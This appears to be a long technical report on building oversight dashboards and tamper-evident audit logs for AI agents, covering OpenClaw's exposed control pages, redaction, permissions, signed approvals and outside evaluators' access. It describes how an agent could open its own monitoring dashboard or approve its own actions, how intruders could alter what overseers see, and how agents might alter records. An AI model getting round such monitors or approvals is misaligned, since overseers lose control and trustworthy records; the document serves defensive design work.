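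The agent may get access to the dashboard without anyone having granted it. If it works in the user's browser, where she is logged in to the dashboard, it can open any page she can. If she can approve actions, it may be able to approve its own. Magentic-UI avoids this by giving the agent a separate browser in a container, without the user's logged-in sessions. An agent can have a copy of its earlier steps when it needs them to continue, but it should not have access to alerts, thresholds or reviewers' notes. Approving an action should require a login that the agent can't use. Feedback for the agent should go to it as a message, which the log records like any other instruction.

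## Running the interface locally or remotely

An agent is less likely to get into the dashboard that monitors it if the dashboard runs on a different computer. But the private details in the log then have to leave the agent's computer, and if an overseer can open the dashboard from home, strangers can try to open it too. Companies usually describe a product as "local" or "remote", but a designer can choose four locations separately.

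| Question | What the answer affects |
|---|---|
| Which computer runs the agent? | Which files, passwords and networks the agent can reach |
| Which computer stores the log? | Who else can read the log, and whether it survives if someone takes over the host |
| Which computer serves the dashboard? | Whether an attack on the dashboard also reaches the agent |
| From where can people open the dashboard? | Who can try to log in |

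AgentGUI's dashboard runs on the user's own computer, but its agents can use a model on that computer, on a rented server or on a model company's servers. If the model runs elsewhere, the history of the run leaves the user's computer at every turn. Zhao and colleagues kept the model on local hardware to protect privacy in their test with made-up patient records.

A program on the host can serve its pages at a local-only address, usually written as 127.0.0.1 or "localhost", which accepts connections only from the same computer. To encrypt the traffic or require a login, people put a reverse proxy in front of the dashboard, which is a program that receives visitors' requests and passes them on to another program. The proxy often runs on the same computer as the dashboard. This common setup caused one of the best-documented failures of an agent's control page.

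### The exposed OpenClaw pages

OpenClaw, a program for running one's own agents, spread quickly in January 2026. During that time, its developer, Peter Steinberger, renamed it from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes growth from about 1,000 visible installations to more than 21,000 in under a week. Owners chat with the agent and change its settings on a control page, which OpenClaw serves at a local-only address by default.

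OpenClaw relaxed its checks for local connections because the page was meant for an owner at their own computer. When a visitor came through a reverse proxy on that computer, the connection reached OpenClaw from the proxy's local address, 127.0.0.1. Proxies usually attach a header with the visitor's real address, but OpenClaw ignored it unless the owner had listed the proxy as trusted. This was a sensible precaution, since anyone can write a false header. However, OpenClaw then used the proxy's address instead, so it treated remote visitors as local.

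Jamieson O'Reilly, who runs a company that simulates attacks to test security, was among the first to draw attention to the problem. MITRE (2026), a US nonprofit that catalogs attacks on computer systems, dates the discovery to January 25. It reports that the researcher could read credentials for connected services in the agent's settings and give the agent commands through the chat box. Anyone who reached an open page could therefore act through the agent as well as read its records. O'Reilly told Krebs on Security (2026) that the records could include months of private messages and attachments.

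O'Reilly also wrote a repair, which Steinberger helped to finish (O'Reilly and Steinberger, 2026, *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*). When a request carries a proxy's header but the owner hasn't listed that proxy, OpenClaw now treats the visitor as an outsider, rejects the connection if the owner has set no password or token, and logs a warning. The repair depends on the header, so a visitor who came through a proxy that adds none would still have looked local.

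### How many pages were open

*Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026) quotes O'Reilly telling the news site The Register that he had seen hundreds of installations exposed to the web. He examined some of them by hand. Eight had no login and gave full access to run commands and view settings, and the rest had varying levels of protection. HackingPassion's *Three Names in Four Days and 1,800 Servers Leaking Credentials* adds that 47 had a working login. He must therefore have checked at least 55, of which at most 15% were completely open. More than eight may have lacked a working login, because some pages were only partly protected. The 1,800 in HackingPassion's title doesn't match O'Reilly's "hundreds".

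Other counts are far larger. The Decoder, a news site, reported an early scan that found 954 installations with open ports. Censys found 21,639 on January 31 by searching for the control page's title. In February, the security-rating company SecurityScorecard counted 28,663 internet addresses with exposed control pages (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) gives a later figure of more than 135,000, well above counts published the same day. A jump that large within a day probably reflects a wider scan more than new users.

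Most of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "exposed". Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* distinguishes between pages that can be reached from the internet, pages that a scanner can recognize as OpenClaw, and pages that a stranger can use without a valid login. Most of the pages that Censys counted could be reached and recognized, but still asked for an access token. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 of its 28,663 addresses, or 45%, as vulnerable to attackers running their own commands. Such a page may be unsafe even if it has a login.

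The trend is equally unclear. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that Censys found 63,070 live installations on March 31, which it describes as a 53% fall from SecurityScorecard's 135,000. The two companies ran different scans, which may explain some of the fall. By October, Censys was counting more than 54,000 exposed control pages, according to ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026). CyberDesserts also points out that closing the port removes an installation from the count but does not change what the agent can do on that computer.

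A company can check whether its own dashboard is exposed by having someone try to open it from outside the company's network without logging in. This gives a better answer than any of these scans, and the company can repeat the test whenever the proxy's settings change.

### Web pages that could reach the local service

A local-only control page blocks other computers but accepts connections from the owner's web browser, which runs code from every website the owner visits. A connection made by that code comes from the owner's computer, so the local-only restriction doesn't block it.

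OpenClaw had two flaws of this kind in early 2026. In the first, a single click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the agent. GitLab's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026) explains that the control page read the server address from the link and sent the owner's access token to that server without asking. According to the security company Admin By Request, this worked even on installations that only accepted local connections. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29.

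The second flaw didn't require a click. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* reports that any website open in the owner's browser could connect to the local service. An attacker still needed the password, but OpenClaw didn't limit wrong guesses from the same computer and approved new devices from that computer without asking the owner. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Vulnerability Allowed Websites to Hijack AI Agents* notes that the owner didn't have to install anything either. The developers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, on February 26, within 24 hours of the report.

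Both the second flaw and the proxy failure arose because OpenClaw's design treated a connection's origin as evidence of who was making it. A local-only address limits which computer can connect, but not which program on that computer connects or whose code the program is running. O'Reilly told 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* that mistakes about trusting proxies have troubled ordinary software for decades. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes another that soon appeared in OpenClaw. A component for incoming chat messages accepted any local request without requiring the password, so strangers connecting through a proxy could put messages into the agent's inbox.

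A dashboard should ask for a login on every connection, including local ones, and limit failed login attempts from any source. It should also refuse connections that another website makes through the user's browser, and add a new device only after a person confirms it. These checks take a laptop owner a few seconds a day.

### What each location protects

The best argument for local tools is that fewer outsiders hold the data. If the trace of the customer email stays on the company's own server, no tracing company can lose it, keep it too long or let its staff read it. The operator also has fewer copies to find when a customer asks it to delete their data. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) notes that a model provider may retain or cache text even if it doesn't train on it, and cites a 2023 fault that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations.

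This argument assumes that the operator protects its own computers at least as well as an outside company would. The OpenClaw episode is evidence against that assumption for people running an agent at home, since many of them exposed a control page to the internet when it was designed to stay off it. A specialist provider would probably make fewer such mistakes, though one breach there could affect all its customers. The assumption is more plausible for a hospital or bank with its own security staff.

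Remote interfaces make it easier to share oversight and to monitor many agents at once. If an agent and its dashboard both run on one employee's laptop, her colleagues can't see what the agent is doing or stop it while she is away. With local dashboards, an operator with two hundred agents on different machines would have to open a separate page for each.

A remote log is also more likely to survive an attack. OpenClaw stores its transcripts as files on the host, where an intruder who takes over the computer can delete them. An agent with permission to run commands may also be able to edit them. O'Reilly told Krebs on Security that someone who controls the dashboard can "manipulate what the human sees" by hiding messages and changing replies. The owner of a compromised local dashboard might therefore see nothing unusual.

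Some parts of the system can run locally and others remotely. The exposed OpenClaw pages were so dangerous because the control page, the agent, its credentials and its log were all on one computer. If the dashboard had run on another machine and shown only copies of the log, an intruder could still have read private messages but couldn't have used the dashboard to command the agent.

### Reaching a local dashboard from elsewhere

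One compromise is to keep the dashboard on the host and give selected people a private route to it. OpenClaw's documentation recommends an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that lets someone who can log in to the host open its local-only pages from another computer. This works well for the owner but poorly for an auditor, whose access would not be read-only because an ordinary SSH account also lets its holder run commands on the host.

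A private network links approved devices over the internet as if they were in the same building. *Hiding Your OpenClaw Agent* (2026), a personal blog post, recommends one such service, Tailscale, for personal use because the dashboard then needs no public address. Every user has to install the software, which is awkward for outside auditors. The post also warns that traffic may pass through Tailscale's servers, but they can't read it because the devices encrypt it.

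With a relay service such as Cloudflare Tunnel, people can open the dashboard in an ordinary browser, and the relay company handles the encryption and login. The relay company can therefore read every prompt and response that passes through, and the operator depends on its service staying up. An operator might accept these risks for reading logs, but shouldn't make a relay the only route to the stop button, because an outage could then leave an agent running with nobody able to halt it.

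A larger team can put an identity-aware proxy in front of the dashboard. AI Engineer describes this as a reverse proxy combined with a service that identifies visitors and a set of rules about what each may open. OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth* explains how to leave login entirely to such a proxy, but advises against this if the proxy doesn't check users or if the agent can be reached without going through it. According to OpenClaw Playbook, a commercial guide, a proxy that connects from the same computer through the local-only address no longer qualifies for this setup, and in that case the owner has to keep a token or password.

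Nick Taylor, who works for a company that makes these proxies, was frustrated that OpenClaw asked him for a second token after the proxy had admitted him. His objection is reasonable for a screen that only displays logs, but the second check is useful on a control page that can run commands, because it still protects the agent if somebody misconfigures the proxy. OSV's *OpenClaw* describes a less obvious failure, in which an untrusted website could connect through a trusted proxy, inherit the user's login and become an administrator.

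### Sending copies of the log elsewhere

A host can also send each event to storage on another computer as soon as it happens. The dashboard then reads from the copy.

If the host sends its events to separate storage every five minutes, an intruder can erase up to five minutes of unsent events. Sending each event as it occurs shortens that period to about a second. The host's credentials should let it add events to the storage but not change or delete them, since an intruder could otherwise use those credentials to erase the copy. The person who administers the host should not also administer the storage.

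An intruder who controls the host can make it send false events or none, so a copy protects only what the host sent before the attack. To reveal when events stop, the host can send a short "still running" event every minute, with an alert if two in a row are missing. For an agent that makes payments, the software could also refuse each payment until the storage confirms that it has received the event. The agent would then stop working whenever the storage failed, which is reasonable for payments but not for collecting recipes.

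At Shah and Kathrotia's 524 bytes per record, a company with 5,000 runs a day and 1,000 records per run would send about 2.6 gigabytes a day, excluding the full text of emails and documents. Leaving that text on the host keeps it private, but it could then be lost in the kind of attack the copy is meant to protect against. The host can instead encrypt the text with a public key before sending it. Only the holder of the matching private key, kept somewhere else, can decrypt it, so neither the storage company nor an intruder on the host can read the stored copies. A chain of hashes can separately reveal whether anyone changed the copy later.

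### Replacing sensitive values before text leaves the host

SlotGuard deals with the text that an agent sends to another company's model. Its designers, Xia and Park, found a case in their own records where an agent had listed the programs running on a computer. One command in the list contained a working access key, so the harness sent the key to the provider as part of the history, even though the user had never typed it into the conversation.

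The simplest defense is to replace every sensitive value with a word such as "PATH" or "API_KEY". But an agent needs some of that information to do its work. It can't open a file called "PATH", and it may conclude that a key labeled "API_KEY" is missing. SlotGuard tries to hide the value while keeping its shape:

1. Rules on the host look for sensitive values in prompts, files and tool results. An optional small model, also local, suggests names that the rules would miss.
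2. The software replaces identifying parts of file paths, email addresses and similar values with labels. `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, which still shows that the file is a PDF in a legal folder.
3. It replaces passwords and keys with random fakes in the same format.
4. It records which fake or label stands for which value, and watches for fragments and variants of the value later in the run.
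5. When the model asks for a tool call, the software checks the labels and puts the real values back on the host just before the call runs.

The identifier behind each label is HMAC<sub>k</sub>(type, value), a hash computed with a secret key k. The same value gets the same identifier throughout a session, so the model can tell that two steps concern the same file. Each session has a new key, which prevents the provider from matching identifiers between sessions, although the surrounding text may still reveal the connection.

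Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions and separately gave four models 200 tasks.

| What the model received | Planted credentials leaked | Tasks completed, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 100% | 93.5% to 100% |
| Generic replacement words | Not reported | 2.5% for all four |
| Labels showing the type of value | 23.5% | 20.5% to 38.5% |
| SlotGuard | 0% | 89.5% to 100% |

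The 23.5% corresponds to the 200 credentials that the researchers had split into pieces, all of which leaked in this condition. A filter that checks each piece separately will miss a split credential. SlotGuard caught the split credentials because it tracks related fragments. It also removed all 20,814 sensitive characters that the researchers had marked in 9,229 file paths. The replacement took about 14 microseconds per turn, which is too short a delay to be a reason to avoid it.

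The zeros apply to values the researchers planted and marked. In a separate test on 30 file names, the rules alone found only 40% of the sensitive ones. Adding the small local model raised this to 100%, but the reported scores imply that about one in six of the flagged names was harmless, and each check took about three quarters of a second. SlotGuard failed to block a path to a private login key in one of 24 deliberately difficult cases. Xia and Park did not test whether a determined reader could work out the hidden values from context. Their design assumes the host is safe, so it offers no protection if an intruder already controls the host.

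The same method could clean a log before it goes to an outside dashboard, although Xia and Park tested only text on its way to a model. The dashboard should mark every replacement, because a person who sees a realistic fake password in a trace may think a real one has leaked. The table of real values needs an encrypted copy off the host so that an auditor can recover the values after an attack. If the identifiers change with every session, an overseer can't see that forty runs opened the same customer's record. A longer-lived key would fix that, but would also let everyone else with access to the log link those runs.

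Even a well-adapted version would help only partly with the customer email. It could mask an account number in the draft but might miss a sentence about another customer's illness.

### Choosing a design

The table applies these arguments to three situations. Nobody has compared whole designs in an experiment, so the recommendations are judgments based on the failures above. A high-risk service here means one whose mistakes could seriously harm people, such as an agent that ranks job applicants. When the European rules begin to apply, many such services will also have to keep logs for at least six months, and a single computer is poorly suited to that.

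| | One person's laptop | A company team | A high-risk service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | On the laptop, in a container without the user's browser logins | On a company server | On separate hosts with access only to what the task needs |
| Where the log is | On the laptop, with a regular backup that the agent can't change | On the server, with copies sent at once to separate storage | In separate storage under a different administrator, which confirms each event before an irreversible action |
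| Where the dashboard runs | On the laptop, at a local-only address with a login | On another machine, reading the copies | On another machine, reading the copies, with a separate and regularly tested route for stopping the agent |
| Where people can open it | On the laptop, or through a private network when away | Through a private network or an identity-aware proxy | Through an identity-aware proxy, from approved devices only |
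| Sensitive text | Replaced before it goes to an outside model, if the agent can still do the task | Replaced before it goes to an outside model or tracing service | As for a team, with encrypted originals for authorized auditors |
| Main remaining risk | An intruder on the laptop can alter what the owner sees | A badly configured proxy can let strangers read the logs | A storage failure can halt the service |

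## Who may look, and how the interface knows who they are

Every design in that table puts a login in front of the dashboard. A login only establishes who the visitor is (authentication), so the server also needs rules about what each visitor may see or do (authorization). Either can fail while the other works. OpenClaw's proxy fault was in authentication, since the software treated strangers as the owner. NovaFabric's early fault let someone with a genuine read-only account become an administrator, which is an authorization failure.

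### Passwords, tokens and devices

A password shows that the visitor knows a secret. After checking it, the server usually gives the browser an access token, a string that the browser sends with every later request so the visitor doesn't have to log in again. Programs use longer-lived tokens, often called API keys, in the same way. Most servers accept a token from anyone who presents it, so a stolen one works until it expires or someone revokes it. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit on public AI models. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Evaluators are still attractive targets because some of their credentials may give access to AI companies' internal records.

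A thief who takes a token at a random moment can use it, on average, for half its lifetime. That is 45 days for a 90-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Short lifetimes also matter because revoking a token doesn't always take effect immediately. Some tokens are signed statements that a server accepts without checking with the service that issued them, so they work until they expire, even if they have been revoked. A dashboard that streams live events also has to close a person's open streams when their access is revoked, or they could keep watching a run for hours.

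With single sign-on, employees log in to all the company's programs through one central service, so when someone leaves, the company only has to close one account. Tokens that the person created for scripts may still work, so the dashboard should list every token by owner. Registering a device adds a key stored on that laptop or phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. The key doesn't show who is using the device, so the dashboard should ask for a fingerprint or PIN before an approval.

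### Who gets which permission

In the customer email example, the employee is the user and her manager acts for the operator. The table lists suggested permissions for the employee, the manager, a developer, an auditor and the agent. "Redacted content" means the events with names, addresses and message text masked.

| | Live status | Full content | Redacted content | Stop control | Log deletion |
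|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (the employee) | Her own runs | Her own runs, except records she could not open herself | Her own runs | Her own runs | No |
| Operator (the manager) | Her team's runs | Runs that need her approval or have raised an alert | Her team's runs | Her team's runs | No |
| Developer | All runs | Test runs, or one real run for a day with a stated reason | All runs | Test runs | No |
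| Auditor | No | The events under investigation | The runs under audit | No | No |
| The agent | Its own run | Its own earlier steps, if it needs them | No | Its own run | No |

The exception for the employee exists because the agent's account may open records that hers can't. If she could read the whole trace, she could see any customer's file by giving the agent a task that involved it. But the exception may also hide from her the details the recipient complained about, in which case she would have to ask her manager.

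The manager needs the full text of anything she approves, including the blocked draft. She doesn't need the correspondence in every other run, and if she had access to it, anyone who stole her account would too. A developer has a stronger case for seeing full content, because masked text may hide the reason the second draft passed the check. Temporary access to one run meets that need without exposing thousands of customers' emails to the whole engineering team.

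For the auditor, Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a way to open single events. The recorder encrypts the content of each event with its own key, which it computes from a key for the whole batch and the event's identifier:

k<sub>event</sub> = HKDF(K<sub>batch</sub>, event identifier)

HKDF is a standard key-derivation function, and nobody can recover the batch key from its output. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't compute the other 997. But a court that obtains the batch key can open every event in the batch. Because the operator hands out the keys, the auditor should first see the redacted list of all the events and choose which ones to open.

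The auditor has no stop control because stopping a run would make the auditor part of the conduct under audit. This is the most debatable cell in the table, since an auditor who watches live runs may be the first to see harm, and a stop permission would then make sense. The agent should be able to end its own run, for example if it finds that it has opened the wrong customer's file, but not to stop a second agent that is monitoring it.

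No one in the table can delete the log, because the person with the strongest motive to delete an approval is often the person who gave it. Records must still be deleted when their retention period ends or when a customer has a right to erasure. A scheduled process can delete the expired records. For erasure, two people who had no part in the run could remove the text and log the removal as an event.

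### Why an agent needs its own identity

The easiest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to give it an employee's login. The log then records everything the agent does under her name. If 40 customer records were opened at 14:29, nobody can tell whether she or the agent opened them. The company can't cut off the agent without locking her out. The agent can also approve emails if she has permission to do so.

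Giving the agent its own account solves these problems but can create another, because the agent may do things for a person that the person doesn't have permission to do. A safe rule is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person it is working for have permission to take it. Suppose the agent can read all customer records and send email, while an employee can read records from the northern region, send email and issue refunds. When the agent works for her, it can read northern records and send email, but it can't issue refunds because its own account doesn't have that permission.

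Every event should therefore name both the agent and the person. This would also add the employee field missing from the Agent Flight Recorder's format. When agents pass work between companies, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signed delegation token that states how much authority the first agent delegates. In the email run, the token for the outside service might cover one query about one customer, and the service could check that the agent was entitled to ask. Nian and colleagues point out that such methods establish who had permission to act, but that tracing who caused an outcome through several agents remains largely unsolved.

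Standards for this are at an early stage. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Each record would carry an identifier for the agent, which should stay the same when the agent restarts, and another for the session. It would also carry one of five trust levels:

| Level | How well the agent's identity is established |
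|---|---|
| L0 | The agent has no cryptographic identity |
| L1 | The agent has its own keys, but nobody else vouches for them |
| L2 | An outside authority has signed the agent's identity |
| L3 | The agent and the other party have verified each other |
| L4 | As L3, with continuous monitoring and checks for withdrawn credentials |

The proposal is one person's draft, dated March 29, 2026. No IETF group had adopted it by then, and that version was due to expire on September 29. A company can use the draft's fields, but it can't yet claim to follow a standard. The levels also describe only identity, so an L4 agent may still send the wrong email.

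To protect privacy, Sharif's draft would use a pseudonym or a role to identify a person who overrides an agent. A role doesn't show who acted if six managers share it. A pseudonym works if the company keeps a protected table linking each pseudonym to a person. The draft's optional signature uses the agent's key, so it can show which agent wrote a record but can't prove that a manager approved anything.

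### What "approved" should prove

A log entry that reads "approved: manager" could come from a click on an earlier draft, from a colleague using her computer, or from the agent itself. A digital signature can rule out most of these. The manager's device computes the signature with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. For the customer email, the procedure could work like this:

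1. The gateway freezes the call that the agent proposed, including the recipients, the full text and any attachments, and computes its hash.
2. The manager's screen shows her the text of the frozen call, next to the draft that the rule blocked.
3. She confirms on her registered device with a fingerprint or PIN. The device signs the hash, the run's identifier, an expiry time and a number that it never uses again.
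4. Just before sending, the gateway computes the hash of the call it is about to run. It refuses to send the email if the hash has changed, the signature is invalid or out of date, the number has appeared before, or the manager has no authority over this email.
5. The gateway stores the signature in the approval field.

In symbols, where H is the hash function:

signature = Sign<sub>manager's key</sub>(H(call), run, expiry, number)

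If the agent adds a second recipient after the approval, H(call) changes and the email isn't sent. Attaching an old approval to a new email fails for the same reason, and the number prevents the agent from sending the approved email twice. The authority check can also stop employees from approving emails for tasks they assigned, provided the log names the employee who assigned each task.

The signature can't prove that the manager read the email. It also doesn't protect her from an intruder who controls the dashboard, because the intruder could display a harmless draft while sending her device the hash of a different one. The device could guard against this if it displayed the recipients and text on its own screen and computed the hash from what it displayed. That is practical for an email on a phone, but hardly practical for a change to 300 files of code.

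Managers will also want to approve many actions at once, such as every email to one customer today. The log should record this as a rule the manager made, and mark the emails that follow as "allowed by rule". If it marked each email "approved", an auditor would think the manager had seen them all.

### When the viewer is an outsider

Outside evaluators are a hard case because they need to see what a company would prefer to keep private, and they have to use accounts the company controls. There is some evidence that letting them in is worthwhile. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR had more limited access that summer at OpenAI, where it investigated the agents'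 attack on Hugging Face. Its staff couldn't query the model involved or open the infrastructure data directly.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the private material and report their conclusions. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for METR at Anthropic come from Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company. The fullest published terms for OpenAI are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the Apollo statements quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

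| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, with no end date announced | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
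| What the company may redact | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
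| What the evaluator may say about redactions | What kind they were and whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

METR's first task at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can test versions of the model saved during the run, read its transcripts and see what the monitors flagged. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it closer to a contractor than an auditor. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can ask assessors to delay publication.

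OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Charnock and colleagues recommend instead that evaluators get what they request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. Transluce will at least publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

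Anthropic's stated terms are better, but the first large report shows how little the public can learn even when reviewers have wide access. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

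For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the narrow categories it announced in October. Most of the work took place before the announcement, which may explain the difference. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but readers can't check whether it applied to each redaction and have to rely on METR, which published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Permission to see a record is separate from permission to publish it, and an agreement should specify both.

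The scope of access can be just as contentious. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. The published description provided for access to "selected" models and "relevant" data, and either side can interpret those words in its own favor. An attached permission list naming each system, training run and date range would have made it much easier to tell who was right.

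Having evaluators work on company laptops or on site is more secure than sending them an API key, because the credentials stay on equipment that the company can lock. Charnock and colleagues also suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they take away and supervising what they do on site. Supervision is the most awkward of these measures, because the company would be watching the people who are evaluating it.

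### Logging the viewers

The trace of the customer email contains private details, so the interface should log each time someone opens it. Each log entry should record who opened which run, when, from which device, for what stated reason, and whether they saw the full or the redacted version. If the details leak again, the company can check who had read them. It may also notice a stolen account, for instance when someone who normally opens ten traces a day opens 400 in an hour.

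The viewing log can also expose an investigation. If an auditor opens every run that one manager approved, anyone who reads the log can guess what the auditor suspects, and the manager may have an explanation ready before the first interview. The danger to whistleblowers is greater. If a regulator receives a complaint describing one run, and the log shows that three people opened its trace in the previous month, the company can narrow its suspects to those three.

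It's better to log every view of full content and restrict who can read the log than to keep no log at all. Having no log would protect these people, but it would also protect an employee who reads customers' records out of curiosity. Software can check the log for unusual numbers of views without showing anyone a name. Names should be shown only if two people outside the team concerned agree and state a reason, and the system should record that lookup too. When outside evaluators' views are logged, someone other than the team being assessed should hold the log. At OpenAI this could be the board's Safety and Security Committee, which already hears disputes over access and will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

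Redacted traces need less protection, so the dashboard could count how often people open them and delete the viewers' names after a few days. An employee who could confirm her suspicion from the redacted version would then be named in the record only for those few days. She would still be easy to identify if only she and her manager had known about the email.

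## Audit trails that show whether a log was changed

Logs of who opened each trace, and of refusals and approvals, are useful only if the people named in them can't edit them. After the complaint about the customer email, someone at the company may want to change the log to show that the policy check allowed the first draft. Anyone with write access to an ordinary log can do that in seconds, and an auditor reading it a month later can't tell that it was changed.

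An *append-only log* is kept in storage that accepts new entries but blocks edits and deletions. A *tamper-evident* audit trail may allow changes, but a later check will reveal them. Many systems use both, because append-only storage prevents mistakes and ordinary misuse, while tamper evidence can also reveal changes made by the person who runs the storage.

### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection on a scale from 0 to 3. The table's right-hand column follows from how each level works but is not part of their scale.

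| Level | How it works | Who can still change an entry unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | A text file or an ordinary database table | Anyone with write access |
| 1: append-only | The storage refuses to delete or reorder entries | Anyone who controls the storage itself |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry contains a hash of the one before it | Anyone who can also rewrite every later entry |
| 3: signed | Someone signs entries or batches with a private key | Anyone who holds the private key |

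A company that signs its own log can change "blocked" to "allowed", rebuild the chain and sign it again, so its signature can't settle a dispute about whether it altered the log. Nian and colleagues put signing at the top of their scale because outsiders can check a signature without relying on the company's system. This helps when the suspect is an intruder or a storage provider. When the suspect is the company, an auditor needs an earlier signature or hash that somebody else has kept, and the scale doesn't measure whether one exists.

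A company can raise a finished log's level by signing it, but Nian and colleagues point out that the signature can't show whether anyone changed the log before it was signed. If OpenAI had signed its copy of the agents' message board, the signature would have protected METR's evidence from then on, but it couldn't have shown whether agents had changed messages earlier.

### A chain of four entries

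SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, or to recover a text from its hash except by guessing.

In a hash chain, every entry stores the hash of the entry before it. Sharif, in the draft log format for agents, writes the rule as

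prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record N−1)

The record includes its own stored hash, so each hash depends on everything earlier in the log. Here is a chain for part of the customer email run, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads customer records | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Policy check: first draft blocked | 7c1e | b094 |
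| 3 | Manager approves second draft | b094 | 2fd8 |
| 4 | Agent sends second draft | 2fd8 | e63a |

If someone changes "blocked" to "allowed" in entry 2, the hash of entry 2 becomes 41c7, but entry 3 still stores the old hash, b094. That person can update the hash stored in entry 3, but this changes entry 3's own hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 4.

| What the editor changes | Does entry 3 match entry 2? | Does entry 4 match entry 3? | Is the last hash still e63a? |
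|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entry 2 | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Entry 2, and the hash stored in entry 3 | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Entry 2, and the hashes stored in entries 3 and 4 | Yes | Yes | **No** |

A careless edit breaks only one comparison in the chain, but an editor who wants to hide the change has to redo every later link. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a checkpoint for agents' tool calls, is therefore slightly misleading when it states that an edit breaks every later link. At about 50 microseconds an entry, a computer can rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a minute.

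After the full rewrite, every hash comparison inside the log succeeds. Only someone who knows that the last hash used to be e63a can tell that the log was changed, so a copy of that hash has to be kept where the editor can't reach it.

Harmless reformatting also changes a hash. If a database returns an entry's fields in a different order, the check fails even though nobody has tampered with the entry. Sharif's draft and the Flight Recorder therefore both require each entry to be written out in one exact format before it is hashed.

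### Keys that change after every entry

Much of this goes back to the late 1990s, when the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* and, in 1999, a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*. They combined the hash chain from earlier work with a secret key that changes after every entry.

They considered a computer that keeps an honest log until an intruder takes it over. The computer and a trusted machine elsewhere begin with the same key, A<sub>0</sub>. For each entry, the computer uses the current key to calculate a code that covers the chain so far. It then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one:

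A<sub>j+1</sub> = H(A<sub>j</sub>)

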